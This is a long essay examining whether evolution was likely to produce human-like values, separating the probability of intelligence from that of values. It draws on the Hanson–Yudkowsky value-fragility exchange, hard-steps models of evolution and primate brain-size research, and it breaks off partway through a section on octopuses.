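# Was the universe unlikely to produce human-like values? Separating the evolution of intelligence from the evolution of values

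## What is being asked, and what are the two events?

Human values, in the sense used here, are the things people care about for their own sake, such as their children, the company of friends, fairness, music and relief from pain. Money doesn't count for most people, who want it only as a means to other things. Human values, like human hands and human intelligence, have a history that could have gone differently. This raises two questions. The first is how probable it was that an intelligent species, meaning one that reasons abstractly and builds a technological civilisation, would end up with values like ours. The second is whether humanity was lucky, if that was improbable. Biology and probability theory bear on the first question. The second is more a question for metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what it is for something to be good.

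### The exchange of January 2009

The question took this form in the comments on *Value is Fragile*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. The post was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers. He argued that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that steer it inherit, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals". By metamorals he seems to have meant the standards people use when they criticise and revise their morals.

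He said he would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, but he thought it would come about only if the chain of inheritance held. If the chain broke, he expected something dull. His stock example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that always chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

Three thought experiments support the argument. In the first, a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it replays a single optimal experience forever. In the second, a mind wants the feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything outside it. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the third, a mind makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy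 them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether such a mind is possible.

He concluded from these cases that a future shaped by values only slightly different from ours could lose nearly everything we care about. This thesis, called value fragility, is stronger than the claim that human values are complicated. If the worth of a future were the sum of ten equal parts, losing one part would remove a tenth of the total. If it were the product of ten factors, a single factor of zero would reduce the whole to zero. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but his picture is closer to the product, at least for some factors. He wrote that more than one "single blow" would destroy all value, but that not every single blow would.

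This thesis concerns what happens if human values change or disappear, not how probable they were in the first place. Hanson asked about that probability in his comment, after saying that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the grand conclusion. Did Yudkowsky think the universe had been "terribly unlikely and therefore terribly lucky" to produce values like ours rather than different ones, or were such rare good values unlikely only in the stage after ours? Hanson did not spell out the worry behind the question, but it is not hard to reconstruct. If almost every set of values leads to a worthless future, and an aimless process produced ours, then either that outcome was extremely unlikely or good values were never so improbable. Anyone who takes the second view must explain why good values would be improbable next time, when the minds in question are our successors.

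In a short answer, Yudkowsky pointed to his earlier dialogue, in which human value is a "moral miracle" that is not really a miracle. He observed that when we call evolution's winding path fortunate, we are judging it by the human values it produced. He was commenting on the word "lucky" and did not estimate how likely the path was.

Another commenter replied that the universe almost certainly was unlikely to produce our values, because of the way we evolved, but distinguished two events. The first is that a species evolves to intelligence with the particular values we have. The second is that a species that has evolved to intelligence with some particular values decides that it likes them.

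### The question as a product

Writing the two events as probabilities makes it easier to see where an answer could go wrong. Let I stand for a species evolving intelligence, V for its having these particular values, and L for its liking the values it has. A vertical bar means "given". The probability that all three hold is then

P(I) × P(V | I) × P(L | I and V).

The first two factors together give the probability of the first event, an intelligent species with these values. The last factor is the probability of the second event, the liking, given those values.

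An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to keep the factors separate. If one life-bearing planet in a million produces an intelligent species, one intelligent species in a thousand has values like ours, and 99 in a hundred of those species like the values they have, the combined probability is about one in a billion. Most of that improbability comes from producing an intelligent species at all. One intelligent species in a thousand still has human-like values, so somebody who saw only the combined figure might think those values were much rarer among intelligent species than they are.

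Hanson's wording suggests that he is asking about the middle factor, P(V | I). He asked about human-like values "rather than some other values", which compares species that already have values and can act on them. Proving that intelligence is extremely rare would not answer his question. The factor is still P(V | I) rather than P(V), because whatever makes a lineage intelligent may also favour some values over others.

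The commenter stated the second event for a species with "some particular values", whatever they are, so the last factor depends on how likely any species is to like its own values, not just how likely humans are to like theirs. If that probability is close to 1 for every species, the fact that humans like their values doesn't distinguish them, since beings with values we find repellent would be just as content with their own. The probability need not be exactly 1, even though valuing something may seem to include liking it, because people sometimes disapprove of their own wants. A smoker, for example, may wish she did not want cigarettes.

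Two further choices change the size of the numbers, and people who argue about this often make them silently. Hanson asked about the universe, while the commenter spoke of a species. If the first event has probability p on each suitable planet, and there are N such planets whose histories run independently, then the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a billion and N is a trillion, about a thousand planets would have species like us, and there would almost certainly be at least one. So the universe could have been likely to produce human-like values even if any given planet was very unlikely to.

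The other choice is how much detail goes into "human-like". A broad description might include only avoiding pain and caring for some others. A fine one adds humour, romantic love and a taste for novelty. Every species that fits the fine description also fits the broad one, so

P(fine V | I) ≤ P(broad V | I),

and each added detail can only lower the number or leave it alone. With enough detail the values of any species, or of any single person, become unique. "Human-like values are improbable" is therefore not yet a claim that anyone could check. It becomes one when somebody says how human-like.

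### Why evolved creatures want things other than fitness

Any estimate of P(V | I) depends on how evolution produces wants. In natural selection, heritable traits become more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than others do. An organism's fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring it can be expected to leave. Biologists often use a wider notion, inclusive fitness, which also counts the organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related.

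Evolution rewards only reproduction, yet it produces creatures that want other things, as the taste for sugar shows. Among our ancestors, those who sought out ripe fruit got more energy and on average left more descendants, so genes that build a brain which finds sweetness pleasant spread. Those genes built no concept of energy or descendants, but the liking for sweetness worked well enough without either because it was reason enough to eat the fruit.

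A trait that a biologist would describe as a means to reproduction is an end for the creature that has it. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky described this as the difference between executing adaptations and maximising fitness, and wrote that natural selection had turned subgoals of reproduction into "decontextualized unconditional emotions". They are unconditional in that a parent loves a child without first calculating the chance of grandchildren, and still loves the child if it turns out to be infertile. Genes build a brain that finds some things rewarding and that learns, and upbringing and culture then strongly influence what the adult comes to care about.

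The gap between wants and fitness becomes visible when surroundings change. Hanson returned to the dispute sixteen years later in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his paraphrase, they argued that even if you know natural selection produced a mind, you can predict little about what it will want outside the conditions of that selection. It would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose, or sex with contraception. People still want sweetness when it comes from sucralose, which supplies almost no energy, and sex when contraception prevents the reproduction that explains why sexual desire exists.

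The peacock's giant tail, another example in the same list, is a different kind of case. Peahens choose mates partly by their tails, so a fine tail raises a male's fitness, and this doesn't depend on a novel environment. The tail shows how hard it can be to predict what a species will prefer, even under the conditions in which it evolved. This kind of example is more informative about P(V | I), because to show that a value was improbable, one has to show that selection could easily have produced a different one. The fact that humans want sugar rather than offspring doesn't show this, since a liking for sweetness may be just what one should expect in any fruit-eating animal.

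Yudkowsky considered the objection that boredom must be universal because it evolved in humans for its usefulness and minds without it would fail. His reply drew on the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, a standard problem in artificial intelligence. An agent that faces several options with unknown payoffs should spend some time trying them, because otherwise it may miss the good ones. But every trial uses time or resources, so once the agent has learned enough, the efficient course is to repeat the best option it has found. This reasoning supports a limited amount of searching, but not the human appetite for a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky concluded that this appetite is one of many algorithms that would have worked.

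The argument is a good one against the claim that every capable mind must get bored as we do, but it is less useful for the question about evolution. His conclusion concerned "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers", idealised agents that assign a number to every outcome and choose the action with the highest average. P(V | I) concerns a much narrower population, the intelligent species that natural selection tends to produce. These species have bodies and limited brains, and they live in changing environments, where last year's best option may not be best now. A value that is very rare among all possible maximisers could be either common or rare among evolved species, and the exploration argument alone doesn't show which.

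### Unlikely, surprising, lucky

Hanson's phrase was "unlikely and therefore terribly lucky", and the "therefore" passes over some distinctions that a lottery makes plain.

A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so whichever one comes up had a probability of about one in 14 million. In most weeks, nobody should find such an unlikely result puzzling, because some combination had to come up and all were equally likely.

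A result is surprising, in the sense of calling for an explanation, when a rival account would have made it much more probable. Suppose the winner of a lottery turns out to be the organiser's brother, who bought one ticket. If the draw was fair, his chance of winning was one in 14 million. If the organiser rigged it for him, he was almost certain to win. Even someone who had put the chance of such a fix at one in ten thousand should now think it about 1,400 times as likely as a fair draw. The numbers drawn are as probable as any other week's, but this result calls for an explanation because it heavily favours a competing hypothesis.

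A result is lucky only if it is also good by some standard. The combination drawn is lucky only for the person who holds the matching ticket. If no one holds that ticket, no one was lucky, even though the draw was just as improbable.

In the case of values, a small P(V | I) would show only that human-like values were unlikely. They would also be surprising if some rival account made them much more likely than an undirected scatter of possible values would. One such account is that no species can build a civilisation without cooperating, and that cooperation brings certain values with it. Another is that there are moral truths which sufficiently intelligent creatures tend to discover. To call the outcome lucky, one must add that human values are good, and say by what standard. Yudkowsky's brief reply to Hanson is strongest on this point. A lottery player buys the ticket before the draw, but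 evolution produced the standard by which humans find their own values good along with the values themselves.

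## How improbable was the evolution of intelligence?

The first factor in the product, P(I), is the chance that a suitable planet produces an intelligent species. Most people who try to estimate it start from a lifeless planet, so their figures include the chance that life begins. Nobody can yet estimate P(I) by counting the planets where intelligence evolved, because Earth is the only inhabited planet anyone has examined.

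### Why our own existence tells us so little

One success in one trial is not even weak evidence that intelligence is common. The physicist Brandon Carter explained why with an analogy in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Somebody is losing wheat from a barn and wants to know whether mice or rats are mostly to blame. He sets a mousetrap, which a rat would hardly ever set off, and catches a mouse. Unless mice were very rare, the first catch would have been a mouse on either theory, so it favours neither.

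Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion. Earth's example therefore can't tell us which rate is closer to the truth, provided the universe is large enough that observers would evolve somewhere even at the lower rate. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can observe the cases that contain no observer. Finding life on a second planet, picked at random, would be evidence that life is common, because our existence doesn't depend on whether there is life there.

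### Carter's argument from timing

We can learn little about how improbable intelligence was from the fact that we exist, but we may learn more from when we appeared. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years, and intelligence appeared on Earth roughly halfway through. Carter found this odd. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and the Sun is long-lived because gravity is weak, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to agree to within a factor of two.

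If intelligence typically evolves in much less time than the Sun allows, we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. If it typically takes about as long as the Sun allows, the match between the two times is a coincidence, which Carter thought too unlikely to accept without further evidence. If it typically takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and on the few where intelligence does evolve, it often appears late in the time available. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that civilisations like ours are probably "exceedingly rare".

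He made this more exact by supposing that the path to intelligence includes n hard steps. Each happens at random, with an expected wait longer than the habitable window, T. Steps with short waits don't affect the calculation because they are almost certain to happen within T.

If a step has rate λ, its chance of happening within the window is about λT, so long as λT is small. When n steps must all happen, these chances multiply. When they must also happen in a fixed order, as the origin of life has to precede the origin of animals, only one of the n! possible orders will do. The chance of finishing in time is therefore about

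P ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the rare planets where every step happened. Their n dates are scattered over the window like n darts thrown at random at a line, and n darts cut a line into n + 1 pieces that are equal on average. So the expected gap between steps, and also the expected time left after the last one, is

T / (n + 1).

The rates do not appear in this expression. Suppose there are two steps, with expected waits of 100 billion and 10,000 billion years, and a window of 5.5 billion years. About one planet in 66,000 completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.8 billion years on average, even though one is a hundred times harder than the other, because any planet where the harder step took its usual time ran out of time before intelligence evolved.

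The formula can also be used to estimate the number of steps from the time remaining. If the window is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, then 5.5 / (n + 1) = 1 and n is 4.5, which suggests four or five steps. Carter originally estimated one or two because he assumed the window would last as long as the Sun. Climate modellers later found that the brightening Sun may make Earth unfit for complex life in about a billion years. In response, Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The Earth-system scientist Andrew Watson gave a best guess of four in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life* (2008).

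The estimate of n may be falling again. Using three-dimensional climate models, *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) found that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. That makes the window about 6.3 billion years and n about 2.5. But plants might outlast the conditions in which large-brained animals could evolve. If so, the relevant time left is shorter and n is higher.

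These estimates are loose in any case. Since P grows as Tⁿ, the chance that a successful planet finishes within the first fraction f of its window is fⁿ. If the window is 5.5 billion years long, we arrived about 82 per cent of the way through it. With one hard step, a successful planet would finish at least that late 18 per cent of the time. With twelve hard steps, it would finish at least that early 9 per cent of the time. Neither would be very surprising, so our arrival date alone can't rule out either number of steps.

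The number of steps, n, does not determine how improbable intelligence is either. A single step with an expected wait of ten billion windows succeeds on one planet in ten billion, which Carter thought enough to make us unique in our galaxy. Five steps with expected waits of ten windows each succeed on about one planet in 12 million. Estimating P(I) requires the rates of the steps, which cancelled out earlier.

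### From dates to a probability

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) reversed this procedure. They fixed the list of steps and used each step's date to infer its rate. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life by 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all plants and animals) by 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion, and human intelligence at roughly the present. They assumed a window for Earth that opened 4.2 billion years ago and lasts 5.2 billion years.

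Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how probable those dates are for a given set of expected waits, then divided by the probability that all four steps finish within the window. Dividing corrects for the selection effect, since nobody would be around to date an unfinished sequence.

They combined the result with a prior, the spread of probabilities one assigns before seeing the evidence. Their prior gave each order of magnitude the same probability, so a wait of 1 to 10 billion years was as probable as one of 10 to 100 billion. It covered waits from about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to ten billion billion years.

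Before the dates were taken into account, this prior implied an 18 per cent probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1 per cent chance of developing intelligence. Including the dates reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent. It also raised the probability that the chance is below one in 10²⁴, roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe, from 29 to 89 per cent.

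These numbers depend on the prior as well as the dates. A step that took a billion years is very unlikely to have an expected wait of only a hundred million, so the dates rule out fast rates. They can't rule out slow rates in the same way, because expected waits of a hundred billion years and a million billion years would leave the same sort of history on the planets where intelligence evolves. The dates therefore lower the estimated probability, but how far depends on how long a wait the prior allowed.

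Snyder-Beattie and colleagues knew this and calculated how much one would have to restrict the prior to avoid the conclusion. With three transitions, the prior would have to exclude expected waits longer than about 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They thought such a limit unreasonable because some steps may have required a very rare combination of events.

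That seems fair for the origin of life, since nobody knows how it happened. It is less clearly fair for intelligence. They suggested that language might have needed a particular set of mutations, none of which was useful alone, but they acknowledged that other researchers think selection built language gradually, as it built the eye. If language did evolve gradually, it is hard to see why the prior for that step should extend to ten billion billion years.

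Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result also depends on rejecting the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence. Under this rule, one should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain, so our existence is evidence that intelligence is common. When they put the assumption into their model, very slow rates disappeared and fast ones became probable. They declined to adopt it because it would also support any bizarre theory that posited enough observers. That objection is serious, but the question remains open, and Carter's mousetrap analogy, though strong, does not settle it.

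### Was the planet slow instead?

Carter's argument treats Earth as ready for intelligence from early on. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), a group of Earth scientists and astronomers, challenged this in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that intelligent life evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for it.

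Mills and colleagues' main example is oxygen. For about the first half of Earth's history, the air held only traces of it. They estimate that long-term human life requires at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, based on the highest permanent settlements. Open fires need about 88 per cent, which matters for any species that will smelt metal. The atmosphere did not reliably reach those levels until about 400 million years ago. If the window for a species like ours opened then and closes in another billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it, which is not late.

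Several of the proposed steps also seem to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that an event was improbable. Mills and colleagues answered that a probable event can look unique if its other instances died out. Plants and algae, for example, can photosynthesize because an ancestor took in a cyanobacterium (a photosynthetic microbe) more than a billion years ago, and for a long time this seemed to have happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing independently about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had existed.

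A successful lineage can also prevent others from repeating its success. It may occupy the available niches, or change the environment so much that the same thing could not evolve again. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun.

Carter had already answered the oxygen objection in 2007. Living things made the oxygen, he replied, so if its rise was a consequence of some hard step, time spent waiting for oxygen was time spent waiting for that step. Mills and colleagues agree that life produced the oxygen, but they think that once cyanobacteria could split water and release it, a breathable atmosphere was probably only a matter of time. The remaining disagreement is about whether that form of photosynthesis was hard to evolve. As far as anyone knows, it evolved only once, but that might be because other lineages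 that evolved it died out, or because the first to evolve it filled the niche and kept others from doing so.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and they say it is unclear how typical Earth's starting conditions are. Their case weakens an argument that intelligence is improbable, but it doesn't show that intelligence is probable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version of their own model in which the last two steps could not begin until oxygen had risen and, after that, until vertebrates had reached land. This made fast rates more plausible, but over 60 per cent of the probability still lay on chances below one in a trillion. As before, the prior allowed very long waits and the dates could not exclude them.

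Watson has since taken up a position between the two camps. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) kept the hard steps but added periods after them during which the next step could not yet happen, because the planet was still changing. If these delays add up to Δ, the expected date of the last step becomes

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1).

If T is 5.7 billion years, humans arrive 80 per cent of the way through it, and Δ is 1.5 billion years, the number of steps, n, falls from 4 to between 2 and 3. One of those steps is the emergence of humans. Watson's candidates for the earlier ones are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell.

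Telescopes may eventually help to show whether there were hard steps. If there were none, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets that have life. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, such atmospheres should be very rare, and Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find one. Oxygen can also build up without life, so he recommends looking for it together with methane, because the two persist together only if something keeps replenishing them.

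### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

Palaeontologists have had a similar dispute. Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could replay the tape of life. He thought accidents decide so much about which lineages survive that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would appear a second time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take this line as their starting point. It makes the case for contingency, the idea that an outcome depends on particular accidents that could easily have gone otherwise.

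Simon Conway Morris disagreed, though Gould had drawn heavily on his early studies of the Burgess Shale, a bed of Cambrian fossils in Canada. Conway Morris stressed convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait because similar pressures favour it. Image-forming eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times. If there are a limited number of good ways to see, swim or think, evolution would tend to reach the same solutions in a replay, even if the accidents were different.

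In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), Conway Morris argued that something like us is close to inevitable once life exists, but that life itself may be extremely rare. P(I) here is the probability of life multiplied by the probability of intelligence given life, and he attributed the improbability almost entirely to the first factor. He and Gould could therefore both accept a tiny P(I) while disagreeing completely about how likely intelligence is to evolve once a planet has animals.

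Some of the dispute is about how specifically people describe the outcome. P(I) could be high even if a replay of evolution would not produce *Homo sapiens*. An asteroid helped clear the way for large mammals, and without it there might have been no primates. P(I) depends on whether some other lineage would have built a civilisation instead.

The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that this kind of intelligence is improbable because only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be so many routes to it that the total probability could be high even if each route is improbable. Mayr's count also treats species as independent trials, which they are not. And the first species able to make such a count will usually find that it is the only one, even on a planet where others would have evolved intelligence later.

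### Crows, octopuses and the gap before technology

Birds and octopuses let us test whether intelligence, like eyes, evolved convergently. Crows use tools and solve problems that many mammals can't, although the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Octopuses also use tools, and Mills and colleagues note that the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was presumably a tiny and quite unintelligent marine worm.

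Clever birds might still owe their intelligence partly to what they and mammals inherited from a common ancestor. Mammals do much of their complex processing in the neocortex, a layered sheet of tissue that birds lack. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether parts of the bird brain are the same inherited structure in a different arrangement, or whether birds and mammals evolved their complex circuits separately. Both may be partly true, since circuits that evolved separately could still use types of nerve cell that the common ancestor already had.

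The octopus is the better example of fully independent evolution, and together these animals are good evidence that complex cognition is not a hard step once there are animals with nerve cells. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed that a second independent instance of a transition rules out extremely slow rates, which dates alone can't do. But it rules them out only for that transition. Crows, octopuses and people all descend from the same first cells, eukaryotes and animals, so their convergence doesn't show how hard those were to evolve.

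Technological intelligence requires more than cleverness. A crow that bends a hook solves an immediate problem, while a civilisation needs techniques that accumulate over many lifetimes until no individual could have invented them all. Only one known lineage has accumulated techniques in this way. Mills and colleagues compiled eight published lists of hard steps, and the human step appears on all of them.

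They doubt that it belongs there. Tool use, communication and learning across generations all occur in other animals, and it is hard to name an ability that humans have and no other species has even in part. Other human-like species may also have existed until our ancestors displaced them, as some researchers think happened to the Neanderthals. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that they hardly count as a separate instance of intelligence evolving.

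Watson draws the opposite conclusion from the long wait. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. If the chance per year had been constant since oxygen reached suitable levels 400 million years ago, and the expected wait had been 50 million years, the probability of waiting the full 400 million years would be e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. So technological intelligence was probably not easy throughout that period. It may have become easier later, as brains grew larger in several lineages. The selection effect prevents us from putting an upper limit on how hard it was.

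It is easier to list what crows and octopuses lack than to rank it by importance. Neither has human-like language. Octopuses also live underwater, where fire cannot burn, and are mostly solitary, so they have little chance to learn from one another. If a species can reach technology only by learning from others over many generations, the species that do will not be a random sample of clever animals. That would affect the next factor, P(V | I), because animals that live by learning from one another may also come to want some of the same things.

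## Did the causes of our intelligence also produce our values?

There are good reasons to doubt that intelligence and human-like values are independent. The way of life that made our ancestors clever may also have made them care about certain things, or they may have had to care about those things before they could become clever. If intelligence and values were independent, human-like values would be as common among intelligent species as among animals in general, so P(V | I) would equal P(V).

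Neither possibility requires intelligence to cause the values. Professional basketball players have bigger feet than most people because height helps at basketball and tall people tend to have big feet. Similarly, if social animals are more likely than solitary ones both to become intelligent and to care about others, then intelligent species will care about others more often than animals in general do. How much more often depends on why intelligence evolves, which biologists still disagree about even for humans.

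### Company or fruit?

A primate in a stable group has to keep track of who is allied with whom, who returns favours and who cheats. It may have to deceive its rivals and notice when they deceive it. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to deal with problems like these. Early evidence came from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared 38 genera of primates in 1992 and found that those in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

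If our ancestors became intelligent because they had to solve the problems of social life, they would probably also have come to take an interest in other individuals, grow attached to allies and worry about their own standing. But those problems include deception and competition as well as cooperation, and an animal can use a good understanding of its companions to exploit them. So the hypothesis gives us more reason to expect members of an intelligent species to pay attention to one another than to be kind.

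The older explanation is that intelligence evolved for finding and eating food. Leaves are easy to find, while ripe fruit is scattered, lasts a short time and often has a tough skin, so an animal that lives on fruit has more to remember and work out. Fruit also supplies more energy, and brains need a lot of it. An adult human's brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and a child's can use as much as 66 per cent. Intelligence that evolved in this way might come with a taste for sweet things, some patience and a curiosity about places and objects, but it would give an animal no particular reason to care about others.

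*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) tested whether diet or social life better predicted brain size in more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, by about 25 per cent according to WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains* (2017), while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. For example, spider monkeys and howler monkeys both live in South American rainforests in groups of about ten, but spider monkeys, which travel in search of fruit, have bigger brains than howlers, which eat mostly leaves.

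DeCasien explains in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that she took up the problem because earlier studies contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species. Another found them in species where several males and several females live together and mate with one another. Both teams were able to claim support for the social brain hypothesis because it doesn't specify which kind of social life is the most complex.

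Newer work has put social life back into the explanation. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, noted that the usual statistical method assumes brains adapt instantly when a species changes its diet or social system. They allowed for a delay and applied their model to 128 species. Diet, mating system and group size together accounted for about a third of the variation in brain size that body size left unexplained. In some primates, individuals forage alone and each male's range overlaps those of several females. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that, compared with these primates, a lineage that had spent all 73 million years of the primate family tree in mixed groups, where both sexes have many mates, would have a brain about three times as large for its body. Larger groups, however, went with very slightly smaller brains.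 If social life mattered, the kind of relationships an animal had seems to have counted, rather than the number of its companions.

Grabowski and colleagues also interpret the effect of diet differently. They think leaf-eaters' brains shrank because a large gut took energy that the brain would have used. This explanation fits the data better than the idea that fruit-eaters' brains grew. That weakens the case that looking for fruit made primates clever, though eating fruit may still have kept their brains large.

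Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Results vary outside primates. *Why big brains* linked brain size to both diet and sociality in primates, but only ecological factors seemed to matter in carnivores. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, compared two wild populations of one cichlid species and found larger brains in the more social population.

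None of these measurements shows what the animals care about, and species with similar abilities can differ in temperament. Some macaque species are tolerant and others are despotic, yet *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* found that they are about equally good at working out what others see or know. So even if social life explains why primates became clever, we still wouldn't know whether the clever ones would turn out gentle.

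The two explanations may not be alternatives. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien says that foraging, social structure and cognition probably evolved together. TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought* suggests that in humans, skill at obtaining meat and seafood may have come first, and complex social skills may have grown later out of the same changes in the brain. This order would matter less for P(V | I) than it might seem, because P(V | I) depends on the values a species has by the time it builds a civilisation.

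### Learning from one another

Technology accumulates over generations, so an account of how our ancestors came to learn from one another is more relevant to this question than an account of primate brains in general. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such account, a mathematical model called the cultural brain hypothesis, which Michael Muthukrishna and others developed. The model assumes that bigger brains are harder to grow and maintain, that they hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps an animal survive or reproduce. An animal can get the knowledge by trial and error or from others.

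When the modellers simulated evolution under many conditions, most produced animals that learned mainly by themselves, and a smaller range produced animals that learned mainly from others. In a very narrow range, animals relied extremely heavily on learning from others, and knowledge and brain size drove each other upwards, as they seem to have done in humans. This happened only when animals copied accurately and had access to individuals who knew different things.

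Some values would help a species meet these requirements. Animals that attack or eat their neighbours can't learn much from them, so a cultural species would have to tolerate company. Its young would benefit from being interested in others and wanting to imitate them. But animals can tolerate each other without feeling affection. An apprentice can learn a craft from a master he dislikes, or by watching one who doesn't care about him.

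### Help with the children

The account most relevant to values starts from childcare. Among the other great apes, mothers raise their young almost alone. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* estimates that in human societies, fathers, grandparents and others do about half of the work after early infancy. Biologists call it cooperative breeding when others help parents raise their young, and the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has argued that our ancestors could not have become human without it.

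Part of her argument is that large brains take a long time to grow, so a mother who raised each child alone would have too few children. If others help to feed them, the mother can wean each one earlier and have the next one sooner. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) compared shared care with other possible starting points, such as walking upright and being born early, and concluded that shared care probably came first and made further brain growth possible. Walking upright, for example, is an unlikely trigger because it began millions of years before infants showed the modern human pattern of brain growth.

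If they are right, some of our concern for others came before most of our intelligence, and the intelligence depended on it. That dependence would be a stronger reason than a shared cause to think human-like concern is more likely among intelligent species, at least wherever clever young take a lot of resources to raise and are slow to mature.

Shared care would also have changed the children. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020) argues that an infant who could no longer count on its mother's undivided attention had to win over other people. Infants who were good at reading the feelings and intentions of potential carers, and took on their preferences, were more likely to survive. Over many generations, this would produce people who care what others think of them. Hrdy and Burkart admit that the reconstruction is speculative, since nobody can observe those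 infants, but it does explain a concern for reputation that diet would not.

Marmosets are small-brained South American monkeys whose whole group helps to carry and feed the young. An adult that has found food will often call the young, hold it out and wait for them to come, and *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* argues that the adults mean to help. Chimpanzees are much cleverer and much more closely related to us, yet they seem less inclined to do this. *Better Together* contrasts them with human children, who prefer to work with a partner even when working alone would be just as good, and so seem to value doing things together for its own sake. Chimpanzees seem to cooperate only when it gets them more than they could get alone.

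The wider evidence is mixed. An experiment with 15 primate species found that the amount of care infants receive from animals other than their mothers was the best predictor of whether adults would provide food for their group. But as *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* points out, all the nonhuman cooperative breeders in that sample came from the marmoset family, so the pattern might reflect something else about that family. Azure-winged magpies also breed cooperatively and help one another, which supports the hypothesis in a species only distantly related to primates. However, *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists two cooperative breeders, cottontop tamarins and meerkats, among the species that failed to help in earlier tests. Its own results for the crow family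 differed between males and females.

Marmosets live in family groups, so their generosity shows concern for young other than their own, but not for unrelated animals. Cooperative breeding also rarely leads to high intelligence. By Hrdy and Burkart's figures, it occurs in about 9 per cent of 10,000 bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of 4,500 mammal species, or roughly a thousand species in all, and only one of them has built a civilisation. This doesn't count against the hypothesis as an account of P(V | I), the proportion of intelligent species that are caring, because the marmosets and magpies show only that few caring species are intelligent.

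### Octopuses, ants and bees

Octopuses are the best test of whether complex cognition needs a social life. They are clever, and some even play, but they are mostly solitary. Most die after breeding once and give their young little or no care. Many cephalopods, the group that also includes squid and cuttlefish, eat their own kind. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism for 21 of the 79 species in their sample and had no data for most of the others.

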